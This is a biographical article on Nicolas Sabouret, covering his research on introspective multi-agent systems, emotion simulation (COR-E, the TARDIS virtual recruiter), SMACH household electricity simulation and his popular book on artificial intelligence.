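# Nicolas Sabouret: computer scientist and author of popular books on artificial intelligence

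## Training and first research: programs that explain what they are doing (to 2009)

Nicolas Sabouret is a professor of computer science at Université Paris-Saclay and has written several popular books on artificial intelligence. He researches computer simulation of human behaviour. On his profile page in the French open archive HAL, he places this work within artificial intelligence, specifically the study of autonomous agents and multi-agent systems.

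In this field, an agent is a program that acts on its own, keeps its own state and exchanges messages with other programs or with people. *Modèles d'agents* (Espinasse, 2021), a set of slides on the theory of agents, lists autonomy and social behaviour among an agent's primary properties. Autonomy means that the program runs without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal states. Social behaviour means that it interacts with other agents and possibly with humans. A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose interactions produce the behaviour of the whole. For example, in a traffic simulation with one agent per driver, jams form when enough drivers brake, even though no line of code describes a jam.

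Sabouret began studying human behaviour fairly late. During his doctorate and first years as a lecturer, he worked mainly on the narrower problem of how a running program can answer questions about its own operation.

### From civil aviation to computer science

Sabouret first planned a career in aviation. According to Université Paris-Saclay's profile *Nicolas Sabouret* (2021), he was keen on flying and entered a preparatory class, an intensive course that French students take after secondary school before competitive entrance examinations, aiming for the national civil aviation examination. He changed his mind at Université Pierre et Marie Curie (UPMC), a science university in Paris, during a class on the types of programming languages. He recalls realising there that "computer science is a real science" and that he wanted to teach it at university.

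He then took a magistère in computer science at UPMC and the École normale supérieure (ENS) of Cachan. A magistère is a selective course that leads to master's level and introduces students to research early. He next took a DEA (*diplôme d'études approfondies*) at Université Paris-Sud. The DEA was equivalent to the second year of a present-day French master's and was then the usual way into a doctorate. Sabouret wrote his doctoral thesis at LIMSI, a computer science and engineering laboratory in Orsay, and completed it in 2002.

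UPMC hired him in 2003 as an associate professor (*maître de conférences*), a permanent teaching and research post ranking below full professor. He joined the university's multi-agent systems team, where he could continue working on the subject of his thesis. The team also introduced him to affective computing, the use of computers to recognise, simulate or express emotions and social behaviour, which later became his main field.

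Nearly all of these institutions have since changed their names. UPMC is now part of Sorbonne Université, ENS Cachan is now called ENS Paris-Saclay, and Université Paris-Sud has become Université Paris-Saclay. A larger laboratory, the Interdisciplinary Laboratory for Digital Science (LISN), has succeeded LIMSI.

### The doctoral problem

Most software gives its users no way to ask what it is doing. A programmer writes source code, a compiler turns it into machine instructions, and the instructions run without any record of what each one is for. A user who wants to know why a button has no effect has to consult a manual or help page that somebody wrote separately by hand. These texts cover only the questions their writers foresaw, and they go out of date when programmers change the code without updating them. They also describe the program in general, whereas the user's question is usually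 about its current state.

Sabouret wanted the answer to come from the code itself. He told Université Paris-Saclay that the idea was to create algorithms that reason on code as it runs, or "to ask a process to explain what it was doing". The full thesis title, listed in the computer science index dblp, divides the problem into representation, queries and reasoning. The program needs a representation of its own actions that an algorithm can inspect. A question such as "can you make tea?" has to become a formal query. Reasoning then combines the representation with the program's current state to work out a reply. The title calls the programs "active components", meaning software that runs and changes over time, unlike a stored document.

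Sabouret wrote his earliest papers with Jean-Paul Sansonnet. Two of them, from 2001, deal with how to describe the collective behaviour of agents based on their local interactions. In 2002 the pair and Guillaume Pitel published a language for describing agents. They had designed the language for dialogue, so it had to suit users' questions from the start.

The work also combined artificial intelligence with object-oriented programming, two areas of computer science that Sabouret says he has tried to bring together throughout his career. Object-oriented programmers build software from objects, each of which holds some data and the operations that work on it. An ordinary object carries out an operation whenever another part of the program calls it, but an agent can refuse a request. If it does, the sender needs to know why, and an agent that can inspect its own operations can give the reason.

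In his early work, Sabouret calls this ability introspection. An introspective agent can read its own code while running and answer questions about what it can do and why. The term does not imply consciousness or inner experience.

### The VDL model

Sabouret brought these ideas together in 2009 in his habilitation, the French qualification after the doctorate that allows a researcher to supervise doctoral students and apply for most professorships. Its English title in the dblp records is *Interactions about Actions in Open and Heterogenous Multi-Agent Systems*. A multi-agent system is open if agents can join or leave it while it runs, and heterogeneous if the agents differ from one another, for instance because different people designed them. An agent in such a system has to ask the others what they do, because it cannot rely on a fixed list.

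The agent model he presented there is called VDL. In VDL, a programmer describes each action by its preconditions, which must be true before the action can take place, and its effects, which are the changes it makes to the agent's state. An event, such as a request from a user or another agent, triggers an action. Because the descriptions remain readable while the agent runs, the agent can use them both to act and to work out what it can do.

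The calculation is short. Take an event *e*, and let P(*e*) be the set of preconditions of the action that it triggers. In the current state *s*, the failed preconditions are those members of P(*e*) that are false:

F(*e*, *s*) = { *p* in P(*e*) : *p* is false in *s* }

The event is possible if F(*e*, *s*) is empty, and otherwise impossible for the time being. The agent sorts all the events that its code provides for into these two groups. When a request arrives, the agent looks up the event and answers with agreement if it is possible, or with the list F(*e*, *s*) if it is not.

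A drinks machine can illustrate this, though the example is invented and much simpler than a real agent. Suppose a customer has inserted a coin and the machine has coffee, tea and cups, but its water tank is empty.

| Event | Preconditions | Effects | Failed preconditions now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order coffee | Coin inserted, water, coffee, cup | Coffee delivered, stocks reduced, coin spent | Water |
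| Order tea | Coin inserted, water, tea, cup | Tea delivered, stocks reduced, coin spent | Water |
| Return coin | Coin inserted | Coin returned | None |
| Fill tank | Tank not full | Water in the tank | None |

The agent finds that returning the coin and filling the tank are currently possible, but making coffee or tea is not. When the customer orders coffee, the agent refuses and reports the one failed precondition, the lack of water. If the cups had run out too, the agent would report both faults, so the customer would not discover the second only after someone had fixed the first. No action in the code corresponds to an order for soup, so the agent has no preconditions to check and should reply that the machine does not make soup.

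When a technician fills the tank, the statement about water becomes true, the agent repeats the calculation, and coffee and tea move to the list of possible events. Nobody has to write or correct an error message. The method's main attraction is that the same lines of the program govern the action and produce the explanation, so the explanation cannot become outdated when the program changes, as a manual does.

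The explanation is only as complete as the preconditions, however. If the pump in the drinks machine breaks and the programmer never made a working pump a precondition for making coffee, the agent will accept the order, fail to deliver, and be unable to explain why. The answers are also rather shallow, because the agent can state that coffee requires water and that there is none, but the reason coffee requires water is not in its code. The approach also requires a program whose author wrote its actions as explicit rules. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples and has no list of preconditions to read.

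### Combining services without a fixed plan

In his habilitation, Sabouret showed how introspection could be useful in groups of agents. His most developed example was his work with Yasmine Charif on web services, which are programs that other programs can call over a network. Service composition means combining several services to satisfy one request, as many requests require. For example, someone planning an evening in another town may need to book a train ticket, a restaurant table and a cinema seat through three separate services.

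The usual solution was orchestration, in which a designer plans in advance which services take part and what data pass between them, and a central engine carries out the plan. Charif and Sabouret objected that a fixed plan cannot adapt to a request the designer did not foresee, and that most such systems depend on the central engine. They also objected that the designer divides the task before knowing which services are available, although the sensible way to divide it depends on that.

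Their alternative was to let the services communicate with one another. Charif and Sabouret (2004) presented *A Model of Interactions about Actions for Active and Semantic Web Services* at a workshop on the semantic web, a project to describe online data and services in terms that programs can process. Charif-Djebbar and Sabouret (2006) outlined the architecture in *Dynamic Web Service Selection and Composition*. Users express their requirements freely, and agents select and combine services through unplanned dialogues. Each agent offers services and can reason about what those services do.

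Introspection makes the dialogue possible. An agent that receives a request compares it with its own actions to find the part it can perform. It then passes the rest to its acquaintances, the other agents it knows of, which make the same comparison. In the example of the evening out, the agent that sells train tickets would identify the journey as its part and pass on the table and the cinema seat. The agents divide the task through this exchange, and none needs a view of the whole system. Computer scientists call this choreography, as opposed to orchestration, because no agent acts as conductor.

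The freedom has a price, which Sabouret stated at the habilitation: the protocol, the set of rules for the agents' dialogue, converges only in exponential time. In other words the agents do reach a final answer, but the time they need can multiply with each addition to the problem. Some simple arithmetic gives an idea of what this means. If a request has ten parts and any of five agents could take each part, there are 5<sup>10</sup>, or almost ten million, ways to share out the work. With an eleventh part there are almost fifty million. (The protocol does not necessarily go through all of these combinations, and the figures only show how fast exponential growth is.)

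The agents therefore need timeouts, after which they stop waiting and use the replies they have. Timeouts make the system usable but weaken its guarantees, since the agents may abandon a request they could have satisfied with more time. Charif and Sabouret went on to verify the main properties of their protocol and run it on an implemented scenario. This is good evidence that the method works in principle, but much weaker evidence that it would work in a network with hundreds of services, where the exponential complexity would matter most.

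A partner's failure to reply is also an example of what programmers call an exception, an event outside the normal course of a program. Sabouret studied exceptions over the same period with Eric Platon and Shinichi Honiden. Their papers listed in dblp include one defining exceptions for agents (2006), one with further co-authors on using exceptions to detect intruders in an agent system (2007), and one on an architecture for managing exceptions (2008). In a conventional program, a failed operation normally reports the failure to the code that called it, which can then deal with it. Agents are independent of one another, so each needs its own way to detect when something has gone wrong.

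### When to ask, and in which words

The service agents routinely ask for help, but every question takes time, and an agent that already has the information it needs gains nothing by asking. Sabouret and Shirley Hoet studied how an agent could learn when a question is worthwhile. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward that depends on the results, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. They applied this method to communication, so that asking another agent became one more action the learner could choose. Asking is worthwhile if the answer improves later rewards enough to make up for the time it takes.

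A learner of this kind has to remember what the others have told it until it acts. But each item it remembers increases the number of situations it must learn to handle, and ten yes-or-no answers can produce 1,024 of them. Hoet and Sabouret seem to have met this difficulty, since one of their papers from 2010 is about simplifying the agents' memory. It uses factored Markov decision processes, which describe a decision problem mathematically as a set of separate variables, so that the agent can ignore those that don't affect its choice.

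A question is also useless if the agent receiving it cannot interpret the words. Agents built by different designers may use different ontologies, which are formal vocabularies that list concepts and the relations between them. One agent may use the term "beverage" where another has only "coffee" and "tea". The standard remedy is an alignment, a table that matches the terms of one ontology with those of the other. Alignments often have gaps, and in an open system a new agent may use terms that no alignment covers.

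In 2009 Laurent Mazuel and Sabouret published a communication protocol for agents whose alignment is incomplete. It built on their measure of semantic relatedness from the year before, a number that expresses how closely two concepts are connected in an ontology. A simple measure might count only "is a kind of" links, by which coffee and tea are close because both are drinks. Mazuel and Sabouret's measure also takes account of other relations, such as the link between coffee and the cup that holds it. When the exact term is missing, an agent can use this number to look for the closest concept it shares with its partner. This can lead to misunderstanding, because a closely related concept can still be the wrong one. For example, a customer who ordered coffee may not want tea.

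Mazuel and Sabouret also worked on commands that people give in ordinary language, and in 2006 they published generic algorithms that conversational agents could use to interpret them. The human user, much like the foreign agent, has a vocabulary that the program's designer did not choose.

The habilitation made Sabouret eligible to become a professor, which he did in 2012 at Université Paris-Sud. Around that time, he returned to the laboratory where he had written his thesis.

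## Research on emotion and human behaviour (2006 to 2026)

Sabouret had been working on emotion for about six years when he became a professor. He told Université Paris-Saclay that artificial intelligence had fascinated him because machines could reproduce rational reasoning. His introspective agents were rational in this sense, since they could state their reason for refusing a request. People often act without a reason they can state. Affective computing let him study what he calls "the irrational part of humans", meaning their personality and emotions, and he saw it as a complement to his earlier work.

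Much of his early research in the field dealt with video games. With Magalie Ochs and Vincent Corruble, he simulated how the emotions and social relations of computer-controlled characters change during a game. With Sabrina Campano, he modelled impoliteness in these characters.

When he became a professor in 2012, Sabouret returned to LIMSI and joined Jean-Claude Martin's team, Cognition, Perception and Usages. The team combined psychology and computer science, a combination he considers extremely important in his field. A program that simulates emotion needs some theory of what emotions do, which computer science doesn't provide.

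### COR-E: emotional behaviour without emotion variables

Most programs that simulate emotion store it as a number. For example, an agent may have an anger level between 0 and 1, and the designer decides by hand what raises the level and how it changes the agent's behaviour. Deciding how it changes behaviour is particularly difficult, because an angry person may shout, sulk or leave, and people also leave when they are afraid or bored.

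In *The "Resource" Approach to Emotion* (2012), Campano, Sabouret and colleagues presented a model with no emotion variables. They called it COR-E, for Conservation of Resources Engine, after a theory by the psychologist Stevan Hobfoll. According to Hobfoll, people strive to protect the resources they have and to acquire new ones. A resource can be a car, physical energy or self-esteem.

In COR-E, each agent keeps track of the resources it has, those it desires and those under threat. Each type of resource has behaviours that acquire it and others that protect it. In a queue, for example, an agent can push in to get a better place or protest to protect its own. As in VDL, the agent considers only behaviours whose preconditions are true.

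The agent also ranks resources by preference, with its favourite in first place. If there are *n* ranks, the value of a resource *r* is:

v(*r*) = *n* − rank(*r*) + 1

(The published formula has the two ranks the other way round, which would give the favourite resource the lowest value, but the explanation beside it makes the intention clear.) The value of a behaviour *b* is then:

V(*b*) = total value of the resources that *b* gains or protects − total value of those that *b* loses or threatens

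Campano and her co-authors give the example of a politician and a pop fan queuing for a concert. If the politician ranks health first, reputation second and a better place in the queue third, these are worth 3, 2 and 1. Pushing in would gain a place but lose some reputation, a total of 1 − 2 = −1, so the politician waits. If the fan ranks the place second and reputation third, the total is 2 − 1 = 1, so the fan pushes in.

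At each step, the agent deals with threats first, choosing the protective behaviour with the highest positive value. If no protective behaviour has a positive value, it tries to acquire something it desires. This order follows Hobfoll's principle that losses matter disproportionately more than gains. An agent that is pushing in will also stop if the protests threaten a resource it prefers to the place. The rules don't include anger, but an observer who sees the agent protest would describe it as angry.

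In a first test of whether observers really do so, people watched clips of a queue and of a kitchen fire. They named many emotions when prompted to, but when they just described what happened, fewer than half used an emotion word for any given clip. *An Evaluation of the COR-E Computational Model for Affective Behaviors* (Campano, Sabouret and colleagues, 2013) reports a larger test, in which 113 people, nearly all in France, watched eleven 40-second clips of a queue and rated how believable the behaviour was from 1 to 7. Some clips used the full model and others left out or altered part of it.

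| Clip | Mean believability |
|---|---|
| Full model (three clips) | 5.08, 5.28 and 6.01 |
| Agents push in, but nobody protests | 3.41 |
| All agents prefer a better place to reputation | 3.17 |
| Random preferences | 2.90 |
| No reputation in the model | 3.22 |
| Agents only wait and move forward | 6.28 |

Each omission lowered the score, which is good evidence that the omitted parts of the model matter, at least in a queue. Between 72% and 92% of participants thought the behaviour in the full-model clips was related to emotions, most often anger and frustration. A possible extension, in which an agent protests more fiercely after losing places, raised believability from 3.54 to 4.95 in a separate set of clips.

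But the most believable clip showed agents only waiting, and just 19% of participants saw emotion in it. One participant remarked that rare behaviour seemed less believable, so the scale may partly measure how common an event is. The agents were icons with captions such as "protests violently", which Campano and colleagues acknowledge may have suggested anger to viewers. They also did not show participants a program with conventional emotion variables, so the results don't show whether COR-E does better than one.

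### TARDIS: a recruiter that reacts

TARDIS (Training young Adults' Regulation of emotions and Development of social Interaction Skills) is described by CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, as a training game in which people aged 18 to 25 at risk of social exclusion practise job interviews. The recruiter is a virtual agent, an animated character that simulates emotions and converses through speech, facial expressions and gestures.

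Université Paris-Saclay says Sabouret led the project from 2010 to 2013. However, the grant came from a 2011 call for proposals, and *TARDIS*, a copy of the EU's project record on another website, gives the dates as 1 November 2011 to 31 October 2014. The later dates are more likely to be right for the funded project. UPMC, which employed Sabouret when the project began, coordinated ten organisations from France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. The total cost was about €2.9 million, of which the EU contributed €2.1 million.

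Jones, Sabouret and colleagues (2014) explain how the virtual recruiter reacts in *Interpreting social cues to generate credible affective reactions of virtual job interviewers*. A microphone on the candidate's head picks up the voice, and software measures features such as volume, pitch, speaking rate and the length of each stretch of speech. The designers had also worked on recognising gestures and posture, but people in their practice interviews showed too few of these signals for the software to detect reliably.

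The program uses at least the first three turns of the interview to learn how the candidate normally speaks. It then compares departures from this baseline with what a recruiter would expect. A very short answer to "Do you have any weaknesses?" counts against the candidate, as does speech that is too loud, too quiet, too fast or too slow. A weighted sum of the differences gives a performance index P between −1 and +1.

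The recruiter uses this number to update its belief about how the candidate copes with the topic of the question:

new belief = old belief + α × P

The weight α, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the recruiter's beliefs change. Suppose α is 0.5, the belief about work experience starts at 0, and the candidate's answer scores −0.6. The belief falls to −0.3, and a second answer with the same score would lower it to −0.6.

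The recruiter's emotional reaction depends on what it expected. An easy question such as "Did you find us easily?" has an expected score near 1, and a difficult one has a lower score. Expert rules compare the expected and detected scores and produce emotions such as joy, relief, disappointment or anger. These emotions gradually affect the recruiter's mood, so it becomes hostile after five rounds of anger. Its mood and fixed personality determine its attitude, which influences its choice of the next topic. An aggressive recruiter tends to return to topics on which the candidate did badly, while a friendly one favours those that went well.

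The recruiter follows a prepared scenario and doesn't understand the answers, so a candidate who talked nonsense fluently, at the right speed and volume, would presumably score well. Jones and colleagues report no test of the finished system, only a preparatory study in which ten users acted out interviews at a Mission Locale, one of a network of French organisations that help young people find work. The researchers used this study to decide which emotions to include.

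In *A logical model of Theory of Mind for virtual agents*, Belkaid and Sabouret (2014) gave the recruiter a more elaborate way to reason about the candidate. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and emotions to others. In their model, each belief has a degree of certainty from 0 to 1 and each attitude a strength from −1 to 1. The rules produce joy when an agent believes that something is true and has a positive attitude towards it, and fear when it believes that something unwelcome is going to happen. The agent predicts another person's emotions by applying the same rules to the beliefs and attitudes it attributes to that person. The recruiter can then choose a question based on the reaction it is likely to cause.

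For the test, 30 volunteers played an unemployed young person applying for a secretarial job. They typed their answers and used eight sliders to express feelings such as stress, relief and embarrassment. Each volunteer met one of three recruiters: one that tried to put candidates at ease, a neutral one, or one that asked embarrassing questions.

Volunteers who met the challenging recruiter reported more stress, unease and concentration than those who met the neutral one. Those who met the accommodating recruiter also reported more concentration than the neutral group, as well as more embarrassment, even though this character was meant to relax people. There was no significant difference between the accommodating and challenging recruiters. The choice of questions therefore had some effect, but not reliably the intended one. All three recruiters used the same reasoning program, and the experiment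 can't isolate the contribution of theory of mind because it had no version without it. The volunteers were also over 24 and university-educated, unlike the young people TARDIS was built for.

A further question is whether practising with such a game improves performance in real interviews. CORDIS's *Opening Up a Universe of Employment Possibilities* describes a pilot at YMCA London South West, whose coordinator hoped that practice would reduce the pressure young people feel, but it gives no measurements. Damian, Baur and colleagues (2015), several of whom had worked on TARDIS, compared a job-interview game with conventional training in *Games are Better than Books* and, as the title indicates, found the game better. Comparing a whole game with conventional training does not show how much the recruiter's emotions contribute.

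### SMACH: from daily life to electricity demand

SMACH, a project with the French electricity company EDF, uses agents to simulate what the members of a household do throughout the day. The simulation is used to estimate the household's load curve, which is its electricity use over time.

Researchers often start from time-use surveys, in which people record their activities in ten-minute slots. *A multi-sourced data and agent-based approach for complementing Time Use Surveys*, which Sabouret wrote with Schumann, Reynaud and colleagues (2023), lists the weaknesses of this method. The surveys don't record which appliances people use, and boiling a kettle is too short to appear. At best, they cover one weekday and one weekend day for each person, so they can't show how someone's Tuesday differs from their Wednesday.

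SMACH uses the surveys to give each agent a list of tasks instead of a fixed timetable. Each task has a preferred period, a minimum and maximum duration, and a number of repetitions per day or week. Every simulated minute, the agent calculates the priority of each unfinished task and chooses the one with the highest. The calculation gives some preference to a task already under way, and takes account of how much time is left for it and what else the agent should be doing. Joining another member of the household who is cooking may get a bonus, because the surveys show that people often cook together. One delay can therefore change the rest of the evening, as in real households.

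The designer can also decide how much the agents' habits vary. For working women over 50, a setting that covers 90% of the survey data allows a working day of 2 to 12 hours between 6:00 and 19:50. A setting of 50% narrows this to 5 to 10 hours between 7:40 and 16:50.

When a task begins, the program randomly selects which appliances the agent will use. Cooking involves the microwave with a probability of 0.64, and housework involves the television with a probability of 0.16, since people leave it on in the background. A television stays on for the whole of "watching TV", a vacuum cleaner runs now and then during housework, and a washing machine completes its cycle whatever the agent does next. To produce the load curve, the program adds up the power of all running appliances every minute, plus a baseline for small appliances.

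Schumann and colleagues compared the results with half-hourly records from 300 French households between March 2019 and February 2020. They built a simulated population with similar homes, appliances and habits, and averaged demand across it. The root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors, ranged from 32.5 watts in July to 47.6 watts in April, roughly the power of one incandescent light bulb. The simulation also reproduced the different daily demand patterns of Wednesdays, Saturdays and Sundays.

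This is the most substantial comparison with real behaviour in the three projects, but it compares averages, so errors can cancel out if the program makes one family cook too early and another too late. Schumann and colleagues had also tuned the appliance probabilities using measurements of electricity demand, which accounts for part of the agreement. They give no error figures for a rival model on the same households. They chose homes without electric heating or electric water heating, leaving both for a later paper.

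They nevertheless used SMACH to study ways of reducing demand during the energy crisis of winter 2022–2023. In a simulation of 1,000 homes, they shifted the preferred times for cooking by up to 45 minutes to avoid peak hours. Average cooking demand fell by as much as 250 watts, and most of the cooking moved to after 20:00. Avoiding showers at peak times reduced demand much less, because most French electric water heaters already run at night or in the early afternoon. The simulation assumes that households follow the advice, so it can't be used to estimate how many would.

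### Recent work: faces, mistakes and protests

Since TARDIS, Sabouret has continued to work on virtual agents, some of it with the French software company DAVI The Humanizers. Engineers used to write rules that matched words to gestures, but newer systems learn the match from recordings. *Towards the generation of synchronized and believable non-verbal facial behaviors* (2023) presents one such system, which generates facial expressions, head movements and gaze that fit the rhythm of an agent's speech.

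A year later, Delbosc, Ochs and colleagues, again including Sabouret, asked in *Mitigation of gender bias in automatic facial non-verbal behaviors generation* (2024) whether such a model also learns differences between men and women. Their system trains two neural networks against each other. A generator turns speech into facial movements, and a discriminator learns to distinguish these from real recordings. The recordings showed professional actors in scenes about sexism and racism.

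The researchers also trained a classifier to predict a speaker's gender from facial movements alone. It was right for 90% of the real test segments and 81% of the generated ones, so the generator had learned to reproduce gender differences. They then added a second gender classifier to the generator's training and reversed its learning signal, which trained the generator to weaken the cues this classifier used. Afterwards the original classifier was right only 49% of the time, about chance level.

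The classifier now labelled about two thirds of the segments as female, whether the speaker was a woman or a man. The new model had made the two speakers' movements alike largely by making the man's look more like a woman's, at least to this classifier. The test recordings included only one man and one woman, so it is hard to say how far the result applies to other speakers. A new classifier trained on the altered movements might also detect differences that the old one missed.

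Thirty French participants then rated the agents from 0 to 100. The average score for how well the movements matched the speech rose from 43 to 54. Believability did not change significantly overall, but the male agent's score rose from 43 to 54, while the female agent's fell from 50 to 45, which was not statistically significant. The male agent was now significantly more believable than the female one. Delbosc and colleagues suggest that viewers expect more expressive behaviour from women and rate them lower when it is missing. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure viewers' expectations.

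The bibliography database CSAuthors lists a 2025 paper by Sabouret and co-authors on an automatic metric for improving models that generate movements to accompany speech. Panels of human raters are slow to assemble, and the usual automatic measures compare the movements with recordings but don't measure whether they suit the speech. Such a metric could guide training at every step if its scores agree with human judgement.

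Sabouret has also returned to reasoning, this time to study how it goes wrong. A 2021 paper deals with detecting the cognitive biases behind a mistaken decision, and a 2023 paper presents an algorithm for diagnosing such decisions step by step. Diagnosis means working backwards from an error to its possible explanations. Several explanations may fit the same error, so a bias that matches a decision didn't necessarily cause it.

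In 2024 and 2025, he and his co-authors published multi-agent simulations of how violence emerges in protests. Simulation suits this subject because a crowd can turn violent even if few of its members came intending to fight. It can show that a particular set of individual rules is enough to produce violence, but researchers would have to compare the simulated crowds with records of actual demonstrations to find out whether real protesters follow those rules.

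## Teaching, academic offices and the first popular book (2003 to 2021)

Sabouret has taught throughout his research career. According to Université Paris-Saclay, he teaches algorithms, programming, databases and artificial intelligence to students and trainee engineers of all levels. Since 2012 he has taught at CentraleSupélec, an engineering school, as well as at Paris-Sud. According to the author's biography for *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, the English edition of his first popular book, he has taught AI for twenty years, to students from undergraduate to doctoral level. He considers this breadth essential because it makes him question his own understanding of computer science.

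He also headed a master's degree in artificial intelligence at UPMC and was vice-president of its computer science department. At Paris-Sud he directed the computer science teaching centre. He then became director of Université Paris-Saclay's Graduate School of Computer Science, the largest of these posts.

### The Graduate School

Université Paris-Saclay brings together three universities, four *grandes écoles* (selective higher-education schools) and several national research organisations, many of which have their own computer scientists. According to Université Paris-Saclay's *Graduate School Informatique et Sciences du Numérique* (2023), a Graduate School coordinates research and teaching in one discipline across all these members.

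The computer science school covers 22 laboratories. Université Paris-Saclay's *Graduate School of Computer Science* puts the school's share of French research potential in the field at 12%. The school trains more than 1,000 master's students a year and nearly 500 doctoral students, a quarter of whom work for a company while preparing their thesis.

Université Paris-Saclay's *Organisation of the GS Computer Science* lists eight deputy directors under Sabouret, whose responsibilities range from research to student life. The school's council includes representatives of eleven member institutions, along with elected staff and doctoral students. Sabouret says his goal as director is to promote meetings and exchanges between members of the university. This aim sounds modest but is probably realistic, since the laboratories belong to institutions he does not run.

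He was director by December 2021, when the school was still new, but it is unclear exactly when he started or whether he still holds the post. The university's website named him as director in January 2026, but the page is undated and its text seems to date from about 2021. LISN's *Organigramme* (2026), a staff chart from April, shows only that he remains a researcher in Jean-Claude Martin's team.

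### Turning to the general public

Sabouret began addressing the public long before he wrote a book. Soon after arriving at UPMC, he had the computer science department take part in the Fête de la science, France's annual science festival, partly to interest young people in scientific careers.

Public interest in AI grew sharply in 2016, when Google's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In his introduction to the book's second edition (Ellipses, 2025), Sabouret recalls that the public was already fascinated by AI when he published the first edition, and that he wanted to demystify people's relationship with it.

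In 2019, the Paris publisher Ellipses published Sabouret's *Comprendre l'intelligence artificielle*, a 196-page book with drawings by Lizete de Assis, an artist and computer scientist with a master's degree in AI. CRC Press published the English edition, *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, on 10 December 2020, with a 2021 copyright. Both are for adults and teenagers with no background in the subject.

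The book led to invitations to speak at conferences and other events. It seems to have drawn no independent reviews, so there is little evidence of how well readers learned from it.

### From the Turing test to Go

The book has seventeen short chapters. In the English edition, Sabouret (2021) gives each one a playful title and a subtitle stating what the reader should understand by the end. "Winning at Chess", for instance, is subtitled "Understanding How to Build Heuristics".

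After an opening chapter on what an AI program is, Sabouret asks how anyone could measure a machine's intelligence. Knowledge is not enough, he argues, because nobody calls an encyclopaedia intelligent for containing the date Moscow was founded. Nor is difficult arithmetic, since a calculator can multiply 26,534 by 347 at once. Giving a computer an IQ test would not help much either, because the score might reflect the programmer's intelligence or the way someone had translated the questions into data. (In the second edition, he dates the IQ test to the 1950s and attributes it to William Stern, who in fact proposed the quotient in 1912 and died in 1938.)

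Sabouret then turns to the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden program and tries to tell which is which. He uses ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966, as an example of a program that can keep such a conversation going for a while with simple rules. If the user mentions a mother, ELIZA finds the word in its list of family terms and asks whether the user would like to talk about their family. When it has no suitable reply, it turns the user's question back on them.

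The third chapter is about the limits of what machines can calculate. A standard example is finding the shortest round trip through 20 towns. There are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible routes, and a computer checking a billion of them per second would need almost two years. Many of the techniques in the following chapters avoid such exhaustive checking.

The simplest technique is exploration, in which a program moves from one possible situation to the next until it reaches its goal. In chess this soon becomes impractical. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means checking 35<sup>4</sup>, or about 1.5 million, sequences. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as counting the value of the remaining pieces, that lets the program evaluate a position without playing the game to the end.

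Sabouret then turns to methods inspired by nature. "Darwin 2.0" is about exploring as a group, the principle behind evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms start with many candidate solutions, combine and alter the best ones, and discard the worst. The next chapter is about how ants find their way. Ants leave a scent on the ground, and because they complete short routes faster, the scent builds up on those routes and attracts more ants. Programmers use the same principle to find good, though not always perfect, answers to problems like the tour of 20 towns.

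Sabouret doesn't introduce machine learning until chapter 9. He starts with sorting data into classes and learning from examples, then moves on to statistics, neural networks and deep learning, which uses networks with many layers. He reaches Go in chapter 14, where he explains reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method he had used to teach agents when to ask questions. Go is much harder to search than chess because a typical position has about 250 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means considering almost four billion sequences.

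Neural networks and deep learning have only a chapter each, although they dominated the news about AI in 2019. Beginners get a good sense of how varied the field is, but they learn relatively little about the technology behind most of the systems they were hearing about.

### From addition to machine learning in one chapter

The opening chapter is a good example of how Sabouret teaches. In the English edition, *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, available as an e-book on Perlego, he begins with the sum 346 + 78, worked out in columns as children learn at school. This method is an algorithm, which he compares to an omelette recipe. Engineers can build the algorithm into the wiring of a calculator. A computer instead decodes algorithms written in symbols, so the same machine can also multiply when someone gives it a different algorithm.

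To show how such a machine works, Sabouret introduces the Turing machine, a mathematical model from 1936. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a list of numbered instructions. His sample instruction, number 1267, has two rules in the French text:

- If the cell contains 1, write 0, move one cell to the left and repeat instruction 1267.
- If the cell contains 0, move one cell to the right and go to instruction 3146.

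Sabouret does not work through an example of the instruction. As an illustration, suppose the tape reads 0111 and the machine starts at the last 1.

| Step | Symbol read | Tape afterwards | Next instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0110 | 1267 |
| 2 | 1 | 0100 | 1267 |
| 3 | 1 | 0000 | 1267 |
| 4 | 0 | 0000 | 3146 |

The machine has erased a whole row of ones by only matching one symbol to one rule at each step. Sabouret compares this to a choose-your-own-adventure book in which the reader picks up a sword and turns to page 37. Unlike the reader, who can decide whether to enter the dragon's lair, the machine makes no decisions.

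He then rewrites column addition as a list of steps for a computer. The list is only a sketch, and it leaves out the instruction to add the number carried from the previous column. A machine that followed it literally would calculate 346 + 78 as 314 instead of 424. The omission illustrates his own point, since a human reader fills the gap without noticing.

Sabouret takes his definition of AI from Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, who described it as building programs for tasks that humans currently perform better because the tasks require high-level mental processes. Sabouret prefers the term "an AI program" to "an AI", and argues that any intelligence comes from the programmer. In the second edition, he calls Minsky's definition frustrating, because a task stops counting as AI once a machine does it as well as a person. For example, few people now think of satellite navigation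 as AI, though he insists that it is.

The last step is machine learning. A program is itself data, so another program can write or change it. In the adventure book analogy, the author can tell readers to rewrite a page or add new instructions at the back. The result depends on good data and good instructions, since replacing every "e" with a "w" would make the story unreadable. To build AlphaGo, engineers wrote a program that analysed games of Go and used them to produce a second program, which chose the moves.

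The progression works because Sabouret adds one idea at a time and keeps returning to the same few comparisons. A reader gets from school arithmetic to machine learning in about a dozen pages, with no equations. But the comparison with an adventure book makes learning look more predictable than it is. Anyone can foresee what replacing "e" with "w" will do, while AlphaGo, as Sabouret mentions in his introduction, played a move that no human player had anticipated. Its engineers wrote the learning procedure but could not play Go at that level. The fact that computers follow instructions therefore does not settle whether all the intelligence came from the engineers, which depends on how one chooses to use the word "intelligence".

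### Strong AI and the risk of misuse

The last three chapters cover strong AI, the dangers of AI and its future. Strong AI is a hypothetical machine that would reproduce human thought, unlike a program that performs particular tasks. General AI would be a single system able to tackle many different problems. According to Bitely's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a commercial summary of the book, Sabouret considers both theoretical and sees no evidence that either is close.

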